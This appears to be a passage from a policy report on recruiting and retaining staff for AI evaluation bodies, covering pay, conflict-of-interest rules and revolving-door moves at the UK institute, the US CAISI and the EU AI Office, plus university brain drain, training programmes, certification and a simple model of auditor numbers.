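Clifford had left Downing Street only about a year earlier. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* quotes both Clifford's defense and criticism from Tom Brake, a former member of parliament who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy. Brake argued that Clifford's inside knowledge of such a sensitive policy would give Anthropic a huge advantage. Clifford said that companies and governments would have to make the most important decisions about AI together, and that his job was to make Anthropic a real partner for countries that want control over the technology.

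This is a reasonable argument for filling the job, but it does not answer Brake's point. A person can help a company work with governments and still know things about one government's plans that its other suppliers and rivals do not. Some of that knowledge will already be out of date, because AI policy changes quickly, but his understanding of how ministers and officials think will last longer.

Clifford also kept his public post at first, as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, including on AI. Anthropic said he would stay on as chair, but he resigned within five days. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reports that members of parliament wanted to know how the conflict of interest had been cleared. Even after the resignation, the chair of a parliamentary committee said that "questions remain", according to Times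 Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Clifford was an adviser, so his departure did not reduce the institute's capacity to test models. But his new job covers Anthropic's relations with the British government, and he may well discuss which models the institute can access. Sunak, who created the institute and told the New York Times that companies should not "mark their own homework", also now advises Anthropic. These moves show younger staff that working in government can lead to a job at an AI company, though they don't prove that anyone at the institute has treated Anthropic leniently.

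### Rules on jobs after government service

Britain's Business Appointment Rules apply to ministers, civil servants and political advisers who leave for outside jobs. The most senior officials need permission for any job they take within two years of leaving. Those in lower grades need it only in certain circumstances, and usually for a shorter time. For instance, they need it if they had official dealings with the new employer or know its competitors' secrets. Permission can come with a waiting period, a temporary ban on lobbying the government or a reminder not to use confidential information.

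In October 2025 the government closed the committee that had advised on the most senior cases. It gave the committee's work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission, which now oversees the rules on where senior officials can go next. The Commission also approves the exceptions to open competition that help the institute hire specialists quickly.

Such conditions clearly make sense for a tester who has examined unreleased models from several companies and then joins one of them. A waiting period would protect the other companies' secrets, but it would also make a two-year post less attractive, because the researcher might then spend months without work. The rules would not have settled the dispute over ARIA, since Clifford still held his post there when he took the new job.

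### What happens when companies withhold models

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model it had judged too dangerous to release publicly. Five months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a member of parliament that no organization outside the United States had received the model.

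The problem then spread to OpenAI. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the institute the models they launched on September 22 until American officials had reviewed them. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a few weeks earlier. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer rely on having it.

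A seventeen-day interruption is too short to change many careers, but a longer one could make recruitment considerably harder, because early access is one of the few things the institute can offer that most employers cannot. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had called that access "really, really unique" in August, ITPro reported. A researcher who mainly wants to study unreleased models might now sensibly prefer METR, which pays far more, although companies also grant its access voluntarily.

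Losing early access to models would affect some of the institute's staff more than others. Davies's red team finds weaknesses for companies to fix, which is most useful before a model is released. Other researchers can do much of their work on publicly available models, including studies like the institute's 2025 paper on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as research on how to verify what AI developers are doing. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its "most critical asset".

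Public purpose seems the most likely of the institute's attractions to keep people there, since pay clearly doesn't and AI companies can also offer computing power. But the evidence comes mostly from people who accepted the job, and those who turned it down may have cared about the same things and still chosen the money. The sense of purpose also depends partly on access, because researchers would have less influence over government if they could only examine models that the public already had. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

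A legal right to test models would make early access more secure. Narayan said in August that the government would consider regulation if necessary to ensure testing before deployment. Britain could probably make testing a condition of selling a model there, but forcing an American company to share a model against the US government's wishes would be much harder.

The institute's influence within the British government is growing. In a letter dated November 29, 2026, it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and used it to argue for an international agreement. The passages quoted in the Reuters report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published in The Straits Times, concern the risks of AI, not the institute's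 staffing.

He also gave the staff more to do. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer its expertise to other countries and support AI companies with independent evaluations. This work should appeal to researchers who joined to influence policy, and much of it does not require access to unreleased models. But unless the institute hires more people, the workload that has already put some staff on sick leave will grow.

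## The American and European AI offices: fixed pay scales and ethics rules

The American government's center for testing AI can pay its researchers about as much as Britain's institute does, but it has about an eighth of the institute's funding and was led by three different people between April and July 2026. The European Union's AI Office pays much less than either, but it has the strongest powers of the three because it can legally require a company to hand over information about a model.

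The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff test leading models before release when the companies agree, and help develop voluntary standards.

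### What the American center can pay

In December, NIST (2025) advertised a job for an AI research scientist at the center with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. A similar post in February 2026 offered up to $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs' *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). Both maximums are the federal ceiling for that year. Most federal employees' salaries, including the supplement for working in an expensive city, cannot exceed the salary of a political appointee at "level IV" of the scale for such posts.

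The federal ceiling on salaries for CAISI's testers is almost the same as the top technical salary at Britain's institute. But CAISI's offices are in Washington and San Francisco, where AI companies usually pay more than they do in London. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the federal ceiling, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

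Federal law allows some exceptions. An agency can offer a recruitment bonus of up to 25 percent of salary for each year a new employee agrees to serve, up to four years, and it can pay a similar bonus to keep someone likely to leave. With such a bonus, a researcher at the salary ceiling would earn $246,500 a year. That is about $40,000 less than the lowest salary in METR's August advert, and it is close to a second limit, of about $253,000 in 2026, on most employees' total annual pay. An agency can also get outside permission to pay higher salaries for a few critical posts, but this would be hard to do for a whole team.

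Other exceptions make hiring faster without raising pay. Until 2028, agencies can recruit for technical AI jobs through "direct hire", which skips most of the usual ranking of candidates, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. NIST used direct hire to look for cybersecurity experts to work at CAISI, in a notice that cited a "severe shortage of candidates".

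CAISI also recruits from a smaller pool than Britain's institute, because its employees must be US citizens. Many of the people who work on AI in the United States are foreign, so the rule probably excludes a good number of qualified candidates whom the AI companies can hire. Work at CAISI is also in person, with some exceptions, according to its NIST careers page.

### A budget for about forty people

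CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If it spent everything on staff at the top salary, and benefits added a third to the cost, it could employ 38 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts. It could hire more people at lower salaries, and other agencies can lend staff, but this budget can hardly support an office much larger than METR.

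CAISI's work is much broader than METR's. Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations, voluntary standards, security research and the study of global competition. With 38 people, it would have about two for each task. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that important questions about AI go unanswered because nobody has the resources to study them, and that CAISI needs resources as well as assignments.

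A larger budget would therefore help even if the pay ceiling stayed the same. Britain's institute has recruited roughly 100 people under a similar ceiling, so the American center could probably grow well beyond its present size before low salaries limited its hiring.

### Why its directors left

Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the institute under Biden, left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. She later joined Anthropic to lead work on socially beneficial uses of its models. Her move is a clear case of the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. However, she left as the new administration was changing the institute's direction, so her move is weak evidence that Anthropic's pay drew her away.

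Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and government offices find it very hard to recruit people with that experience. He was director of CAISI for four days in April 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not accept certain contract terms, Fortune (2026) reported.

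The Commerce Department gave a milder account. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still onboarding. The official did not say why the department changed its mind, so this account is consistent with the Post's. Burns's employment history was not secret, so if the Post is right, either nobody had checked it or somebody more powerful objected late.

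His replacement, Chris Fall, had never worked for a leading AI company. He had spent much of his career in government and came to the Commerce Department from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, as Bennet reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant as temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department had announced him in April as "the next Director", not as acting director. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the department gave no reason for his departure.

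Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Raman was still doing both jobs. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Burns or Fall left for a higher salary at an AI company.

*Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) profiles Dean Ball, who joined the company in June after advising the White House on technology. Ball had helped write the AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI its seventeen tasks. He did not run the center, so his departure did not reduce its testing capacity, but OpenAI gained someone who understands what the government wants from the company.

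### Losses from pay and losses from politics

Politics explains most of the publicly visible departures. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that in February 2025, NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs in a wider round of federal cuts. Such employees are mostly in their first year or two in a federal post, so the cuts threatened the AI Safety Institute, which was little more than a year old, more than almost any other part of NIST. A commentary in Lawfare pointed out that firing these employees conflicted with the president's aim of leading the world in AI.

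Kevin Stine, director of NIST's information technology laboratory, told CyberScoop that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office, through resignations and programs that encouraged people to leave. His laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Some of them may have had better offers elsewhere, but the government was trying to shrink its workforce, and paying these employees more would have worked against that policy.

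Politics can also make a job less attractive to people who would accept the salary. Many researchers join Britain's institute to influence decisions. CAISI, however, was only "peripherally involved" in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, while the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision. The White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

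By November the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the administration could change or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think closeness to the president might bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, but a researcher who cares about publishing would have good reason to hesitate before joining.

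Low pay mainly deters people from applying, so its effect is harder to observe than a director's resignation. NIST has referred to a severe shortage of candidates, which is some evidence of this effect. Low pay and job insecurity also reinforce each other. Someone may accept half the pay for secure, influential work in public service, but few would do so if a change of administration could end the job within days.

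Several proposals would address one problem or the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for special hiring powers and competitive pay at an enlarged center. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make the center harder to abolish, though the administration could still dismiss its director. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center. The company may want a competent government tester, but it also has an interest in who tests its models and under what rules.

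### What federal ethics law requires

Federal ethics law would have allowed Burns to run the center. It regulates what officials own and which matters they work on, and former Anthropic employees can comply by selling any shares and temporarily recusing themselves from matters involving Anthropic. Recusal would have been awkward for a director, since Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models most need testing, but a deputy could have handled those tests.

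The most important rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The shares of a spouse or young child count as the official's own. A breach can bring up to a year in prison, or five years if it was deliberate.

A test of one company's model would normally be a particular matter. A testing standard that applied only to the few companies that build the most capable models would probably be one too. An official who owns Anthropic shares might therefore have to avoid working on such a standard as well as testing Claude. Testing a rival's model could also be a problem if the result would predictably change Anthropic's value, though such an effect is harder to establish.

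The law exempts small holdings, long defined as up to $15,000 in a company that is party to the matter. But the exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so even $1,000 of stock in a private AI company does not qualify. A senior official can also waive the rule in advance if the holding is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity.

A separate regulation covers former employers. For one year after leaving a company, a new official should normally stay out of matters in which that company is a party, unless the agency decides that the need for the official's work outweighs the doubt about their impartiality. The period is two years if the company made the official a special payment of more than $10,000 knowing they were being considered for a government job. Ordinary pay and established benefits don't count, but a special decision to let a departing engineer keep unvested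 shares might.

Section 208 also applies to prospective employers. Once a tester starts negotiating for a job with OpenAI, the law treats OpenAI's financial interests as the tester's own, and the tester has to stop working on its models. Related regulations apply earlier, such as when the tester sends the company a résumé. Neither rule applies to a tester who hopes for an offer next year but hasn't told anyone.

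After officials leave, another section of the criminal code, section 207, limits their contacts with the government.

| Who | How long | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving a particular company | For as long as the matter lasts | Try to influence the government on that matter on someone else's behalf |
| Anyone who was officially responsible for such a matter in their last year | Two years | The same |
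| Senior officials, defined mainly by pay | One year | Try to influence their old department on any official matter on someone else's behalf |

None of these limits stops a tester from taking a job at an AI company. Someone who led CAISI's tests of an OpenAI model could start work at OpenAI the next day and privately advise its staff on how government testers think, as long as they didn't share confidential information. They could not argue OpenAI's case to CAISI about those tests, but they could still give the agency purely scientific or technical information if they followed its procedures, and much of what a tester knows is technical. Britain's rules can impose a wait before the new job starts, so they protect better against quick moves but also restrict the people they cover more.

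The U.S. tax code lets officials defer tax on the gain when they have to sell shares that cause a conflict of interest. The official must obtain a "certificate of divestiture" from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale and put the proceeds into government bonds or a diversified fund within 60 days. The tax is then due when they sell the new investment. Short-term advisers who serve 130 days a year or less are not eligible.

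### A recruit with shares in a private company

The example of the invented researcher from the comparison with METR's pay shows how these rules work together. After two years at an AI company, this researcher owns $2.4 million of vested shares and expects another $2.4 million to vest over the next two years. The vested shares were worth $800,000 when granted, and we assume the researcher paid income tax on that amount.

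Over two years at CAISI, the researcher would earn about $394,000 at the federal pay ceiling and give up $700,000 in salary plus the unvested shares. The net loss would be about $2.7 million before tax if the share price stays the same.

The researcher must then deal with the vested shares. If there is a buyer, selling them produces a gain of $1.6 million, and the federal tax could come to about $380,000. With a certificate, the researcher can invest the full $2.4 million in an index fund and pay that tax later. This relief makes a real difference, but it can't make up for any later rise in the company's shares.

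Shares in a private company often have no buyer. Anthropic was still private in June 2026, when investors valued it at $965 billion, although it had filed to list its shares. Employees of private companies often need the company's permission to sell, or have to wait for a sale the company arranges. Even after a listing, they usually have to wait several months. The company whose models need testing may therefore decide when the government's new tester can start work on them.

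Until the shares are gone, the researcher has few good options:

- A waiver would be difficult to justify, because the holding is worth twelve times the researcher's new salary.
- A blind trust would not help at first, because the researcher knows what went into it and the conflict remains until the trustee sells.
- The company could buy the shares back, but a generous price might count as a special payment and bar the researcher from its business for two years.
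- The researcher could give the shares away, which very few people would do with most of their savings.

That leaves recusal, which means not working on anything that involves the company. In an office of 38 people, a few recusals could leave nobody with the right skills to test a particular model. Recusal works better in a large office, where someone else can take over, which is another reason CAISI's small budget matters.

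The same law would limit some proposals to share staff with industry. The America First Policy Institute suggests a "Tech Force Reserve" of technologists who would help the government without interrupting their private careers. Reservists could be useful in many federal offices, but section 208 treats their employers' financial interests as their own, so an engineer from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models and might have to stay out of work on standards for the whole industry.

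### The European AI Office's pay and hiring

The European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its base pay for senior technical staff is $52,000 to $109,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The top of that range is less than half the lowest pay for comparable jobs in AI companies' European offices.

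The same range covers the office's policy and legal staff. The Commission therefore pays policy staff somewhat better than Britain's institute does, but it pays almost nothing extra for scarce technical skills.

The Commission's jobs are worth more than their base pay. Staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries, and most of those who move to Brussels from abroad receive an expatriation allowance of 16 percent. The allowance raises a salary of $109,000 to about $126,000, the bottom of the British institute's range for senior technical staff.

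Many technical recruits do not get permanent posts. The Commission normally hires permanent officials through EU-wide competitions, which can take a very long time. It also hires temporary and contract agents for fixed periods, and borrows experts from national governments, which usually keep paying their salaries. In 2024 the AI Office advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, who can serve at most six years on the kind of contract it uses. That is much longer than the two-year posts at Britain's institute, and long enough to gain real experience. However, the specialists must then find another job, and AI companies will be among the most likely employers.

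The EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. They included lawyers, economists, policy analysts and administrators, spread over six units. Only two of those units, one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance, handle the rules on the most capable models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole.

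Gardhouse and colleagues also blame slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities for unfilled posts, including leadership posts. Most recruits must be EU citizens. Member states also need AI specialists for their own enforcement bodies. Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts, so the EU AI Office may compete for staff with the German government as well as with OpenAI.

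EU staff rules on conflicts of interest leave more to the Commission's judgement than American law does. Staff may not hold an interest in a company under the Commission's authority if the interest is large enough to impair their independence, but the rules set no fixed sum. For two years after leaving, former staff must tell the Commission about any new job. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. The Commission could stop a specialist from going straight to a company they had investigated, whereas American law doesn't allow the government to block such a move. A strict ban would be hard on someone whose contract had run out and whose skills were useful mainly to such companies.

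### Strong powers and few specialists

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, with powers that the American and British testing bodies lack. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

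These powers are useful only if the office can judge what companies tell it. The code of practice requires companies to choose safeguards that are "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and largely leaves it to them to explain their choices. To reject a company's explanation, the Commission needs people who know what a better test or safeguard would be. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that METR's whole staff works on little besides the risks of AI agents, while the AI Office has to cover a much wider range of dangers.

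The AI Office's legal powers may also help it recruit, much as Chris Painter expects clear rules on oversight to help METR. A job at the office now offers more direct influence over a company's conduct than one at METR, and for some people that could outweigh a low salary. The powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to say how many.

### Contractors and the scientific panel

The Commission can use outside contractors to get expertise that it cannot hire. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Contractors avoid several of the office's hiring problems because they can pay market salaries, employ people who aren't EU citizens and let staff work far from Brussels.

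It does much less about the shortage of qualified people. €9 million would roughly cover one year's pay for METR's 35 staff at the lowest salary in its August advert, with almost nothing left for other costs. METR is already short of researchers, so assigning two to its European contract leaves two fewer for its other work, unless the contract helps it recruit people who would not otherwise have become evaluators. A single contract mostly moves existing evaluators from one task to another, but a steady flow of public contracts over several years might attract new ones by giving young researchers more confidence that such jobs will last.

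The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Its members advise the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a risk at EU level. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and publish a declaration of interests. Members can keep their main jobs, so the panel gives the Commission access to academics who would never join its staff, but their occasional advice cannot replace a team that spends months testing one model.

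The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they must meet the same standard of independence. A strict reading of that standard could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research, for instance, has a contract to assess OpenAI's models, so it would be difficult to call Apollo independent of every provider while the contract lasts. Under a looser reading, Apollo would qualify, but the same people could then work for both the regulator and a company it regulates. The choice is difficult because there are few evaluators, and contracting the work out doesn't make it easier.

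The AI Office also needs its own technical staff to manage contractors. They have to specify the tests, notice when a contractor has missed something and defend the results if a company challenges a fine in court. If only the contractor understands the evaluation, the Commission loses that knowledge when the contract ends or when the contractor's best researcher joins an AI company.

Private contractors and universities run most of the American national laboratories under long-term contracts. The government owns these laboratories, but they can pay their scientists outside the federal scale. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national AI laboratory for the Commerce Department. If a contractor ran it, it could pay more than CAISI and keep a team together for much longer than a short contract would. But section 208 applies to government employees and generally not to a contractor's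 staff, so a tester there could own shares in the company under test unless the laboratory's contract with the government forbade it.

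## Universities and training programmes: where newly trained researchers go

METR, the government testing bodies and the AI companies all recruit people trained at universities. Universities were losing AI researchers to industry long before outside evaluators existed, so economists have had time to measure who leaves, how much more they earn and what happens to the students they would have taught.

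### New PhDs

Industry hired 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and nearly 70 percent by 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, which uses data from the Computing Research Association. Companies in the life sciences recruited roughly 30 to 40 percent of their field's PhDs over the same period, so the change in AI was unusually large. The number of AI professors that companies hired from American computer science departments also rose eightfold after 2006.

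The shift of new PhDs into industry has since stopped and may have reversed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. In 2024 industry hired 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs, academia 31.59 percent and government less than 5 percent. Stanford HAI describes industry's share as flat, but if academia took all of the growth, that share must have fallen. The number of PhDs going to industry probably stayed flat instead.

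More people now work as postdocs and professors, and Brundage and colleagues think such researchers could become auditors with some extra training. This is mildly good news for auditing, but postdoc jobs are temporary, and some of these researchers may join companies a few years later.

### How many leave universities, and for what pay

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). The paper followed 42,000 AI researchers by linking their publications to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings. Earlier studies relied mostly on publications or surveys, but many researchers stop publishing when they leave universities, which makes them hard to track through publications.

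The pay gap between industry and universities grew most among the highest earners. In 2001 the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers earned about $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in universities. By 2021 they earned $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The industry figures include vested shares and exercised stock options but leave out unexercised options and later gains on shares, so the actual gap is probably wider. Researchers who moved to industry saw their earnings rise 63 percent relative to those who moved between universities.

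Even so, only a small share of university researchers leave for industry each year. The rate rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent during the 2010s and early 2020s, and for researchers under 40 it reached 6.6 percent in 2021. If the rate stayed at 3.4 percent and no one left for other reasons, the average researcher would stay for 29 years. Tenure and the freedom to choose one's own research may explain much of why so few leave, and few outside auditors can offer either.

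These figures describe AI companies only roughly. Akcigit and colleagues count every job outside higher education as industry, so a professor who left for a hospital or a nonprofit like METR would count as a loss to industry. They find that after 2017 young researchers moved increasingly to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, a group that includes Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Their data also end in 2021, before most of the bidding for staff at those two companies.

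Some academics work for companies without leaving their universities. After 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs, and the true share is higher because the records miss most consulting. A professor who works for a company in this way can still teach but may no longer be independent enough to audit AI companies. Anyone who appoints academics as auditors therefore needs to ask about their other income as well as their main employer.

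Universities also take money from industry. The MIT project behind the Brookings article on industry's influence lists Accenture, Microsoft and IBM among its funders. The project's findings are unflattering to the technology companies, and the funding doesn't make them wrong, but it shows how hard it is to find AI researchers with no financial connection to the industry.

### Which researchers move

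Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, studied 60,701 researchers, of whom 8 percent had moved from academia to industry. They used a survival model to estimate how the chance of leaving at each point in a career varies with a researcher's characteristics. Researchers were more likely to leave if they were early in their careers, highly cited or working on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models. Some researchers also moved from industry to universities.

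A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), again found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. The model put the chance of leaving for industry within a year 100 times higher for very highly cited researchers about five years into their careers than for researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. Comparing two such different groups exaggerates the difference between typical researchers, but the result agrees with the other evidence about whom companies want.

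Having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference seems to make top technology firms more likely to hire a researcher. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers one such conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Citations alone cannot show whether publishing causes companies to recruit someone, because talented people both publish more and receive more offers, but the two groups in this comparison were presumably about equally able.

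An evaluator like METR needs to publish good research so that other people can check its methods, and its staff want credit for their work. But AI companies can also use each good paper to find people to hire. An evaluator could keep its authors anonymous, but this would make its work less credible and its jobs less attractive.

### What departures do to students

When a professor leaves, a university also loses some of its ability to train new researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) tried to measure this loss. They counted 211 full or partial departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, of which 149 were to jobs in industry and 62 were to found companies.

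A one-standard-deviation increase in a university's departures of tenured AI professors, four to six years before a class graduated, was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer AI startup founders in that class. Those who did start companies raised about 20 percent less early funding, or $1.66 million below the average. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect, and neither did departures in the last three years before graduation.

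The effect was strongest for students who mostly arrived after the professor had left, rather than for students the professor already knew, which is evidence that professors did not simply take their best students with them. Gofman and Jin also found no similar decline in other information technology startups from the same universities, so a general problem at those universities is unlikely to be the cause. They conclude that the students most likely missed advanced knowledge of AI that the departed professors would have taught them.

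Founding a startup is very different from auditing an AI company, and these results do not measure how many auditors were lost. But auditors need advanced knowledge of AI at least as much as founders, who can hire someone who has it. If the same mechanism applies to auditors, the departure of professors in the early 2020s may be reducing the supply of well-trained auditors now.

Policies to keep professors in universities could therefore help auditing even if none of those professors audits a company. Brookings recommends a government programme like the Canada Research Chairs, which helps universities pay competitive salaries and research grants to selected academics. It also wants academics to have the computing power and access they need to audit the most important industry systems. Computing power is a serious obstacle, because in 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average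 29 times larger than academic ones. A professor who has never worked with a very large model will find it hard to teach students to test one.

### Programs for safety researchers

Programs such as MATS can produce a capable safety researcher faster than a PhD can, but training more people to evaluate AI models may do little for outside evaluation if they then join AI companies. Graduates who join Anthropic's safety team and those who join METR all work on AI safety, but only those at METR become outside evaluators. A high rate of placement in safety jobs can therefore hide a low rate of placement in independent ones.

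Suppose a donor funds a program that spends $50,000 on each of 100 trainees, or $5 million in total. If 40 join AI companies, 50 go into other research and 10 become outside evaluators, the donor has paid $500,000 for each new outside evaluator, about as much as METR's highest advertised salary. The money could still be well spent, since METR has had more trouble finding people than raising funds, and the other 90 graduates may do useful work too. But a donor who cares mainly about independent oversight would want to know the cost per evaluator as well as the cost per graduate.

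A funder could require graduates to work outside the AI companies for a few years or repay the cost of their training. The requirement would probably have little effect on the graduates companies want most, because a company that offers $1.6 million in shares can easily add $50,000 to pay off a trainee's debt. It might also discourage good applicants who have not yet decided where to work.

Trainees' papers create the same difficulty as an evaluator's publications. A programme that helps trainees publish at a leading conference improves their chances with every employer, and the results of Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that top technology firms respond strongly to such papers. A programme could instead teach skills that auditors need more than companies do, such as checking a company's claims against its records or writing findings that a regulator can use. It could also arrange placements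 with auditors, so that trainees at least know what the job is like before they compare offers.

AI companies also train people through temporary fellowships. A company that hosts a fellow can judge the fellow's work for months before making an offer, while an outside auditor has to rely on interviews and a short trial. This hiring advantage is a good reason for auditors to run their own fellowships if they have enough experienced staff to supervise the fellows.

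### Professional certification

Nobody yet certifies AI evaluators, so employers such as METR have to test each candidate's ability themselves. Kalkar and colleagues propose a credential called "Certified Evaluation Professional", modelled on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' certificate in AI governance.

Candidates would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods, interpret the results and recognize when the evidence does not support a conclusion. The proposed tests come from forensic science, where laboratories check whether staff can analyze samples correctly. Where possible, examiners would mix test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators would not know which cases were tests. For example, an AI evaluator might receive a model in which the examiners had hidden a dangerous ability.

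Certificates would expire unless holders renewed them. Holders of another certificate from the same privacy association must renew it every two years, though some AI testing methods could be out of date well before then. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest specialized certificates for particular sectors or regions. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems, would need staff with current certificates to keep their status.

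Certification could enlarge the pool of auditors by letting penetration testers or experienced accountants prove their competence without a PhD or friends in the small community of AI evaluators. It might also reduce the social ties between evaluators and company staff that worry Kalkar and colleagues. But a compulsory certificate would keep out anyone who had not passed, which in the first few years would be nearly everyone. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore introduce requirements in stages, starting with the technical knowledge and quality controls that an overseer can already verify.

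A certificate would probably do little to stop people from leaving auditing, because proof of skill in model testing would be as useful to OpenAI as to METR. A certificate focused on independence and audit procedure would be more useful to an auditor. Certification is better suited to bringing people into the profession than to keeping them there.

### Recruiting more people or keeping them longer

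A simple model shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the same number of people become auditors every year and a fixed share of all auditors quit every year. If more people join than quit, the profession grows. As it grows, the number who quit also rises, until it equals the number who join and the profession stops growing. At that point:

number of auditors = yearly entrants ÷ yearly quitting rate

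If 60 people enter AI auditing each year and 30 percent of auditors quit each year, the number of auditors settles at 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. Halving the quitting rate to 15 percent would raise it to 400, and so would doubling the entrants to 120. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for AI auditors.

Both policies lead to the same total, but they differ in how quickly they reach it and how experienced the resulting auditors are. The table assumes that the profession starts with its steady 200 auditors and then adopts one of the two policies.

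| Policy | Auditors after five years | Auditors in the long run | Of these, with at least five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 200 | 34 |
| Half the quitting rate | 311 | 400 | 177 |
| Twice the entrants | 366 | 400 | 67 |

Doubling the number of entrants produces more auditors sooner, which might matter if a law requiring audits is about to take effect, but halving the quitting rate eventually produces many more experienced auditors. Barnes's difficulty in hiring at METR suggests that experience is especially scarce.

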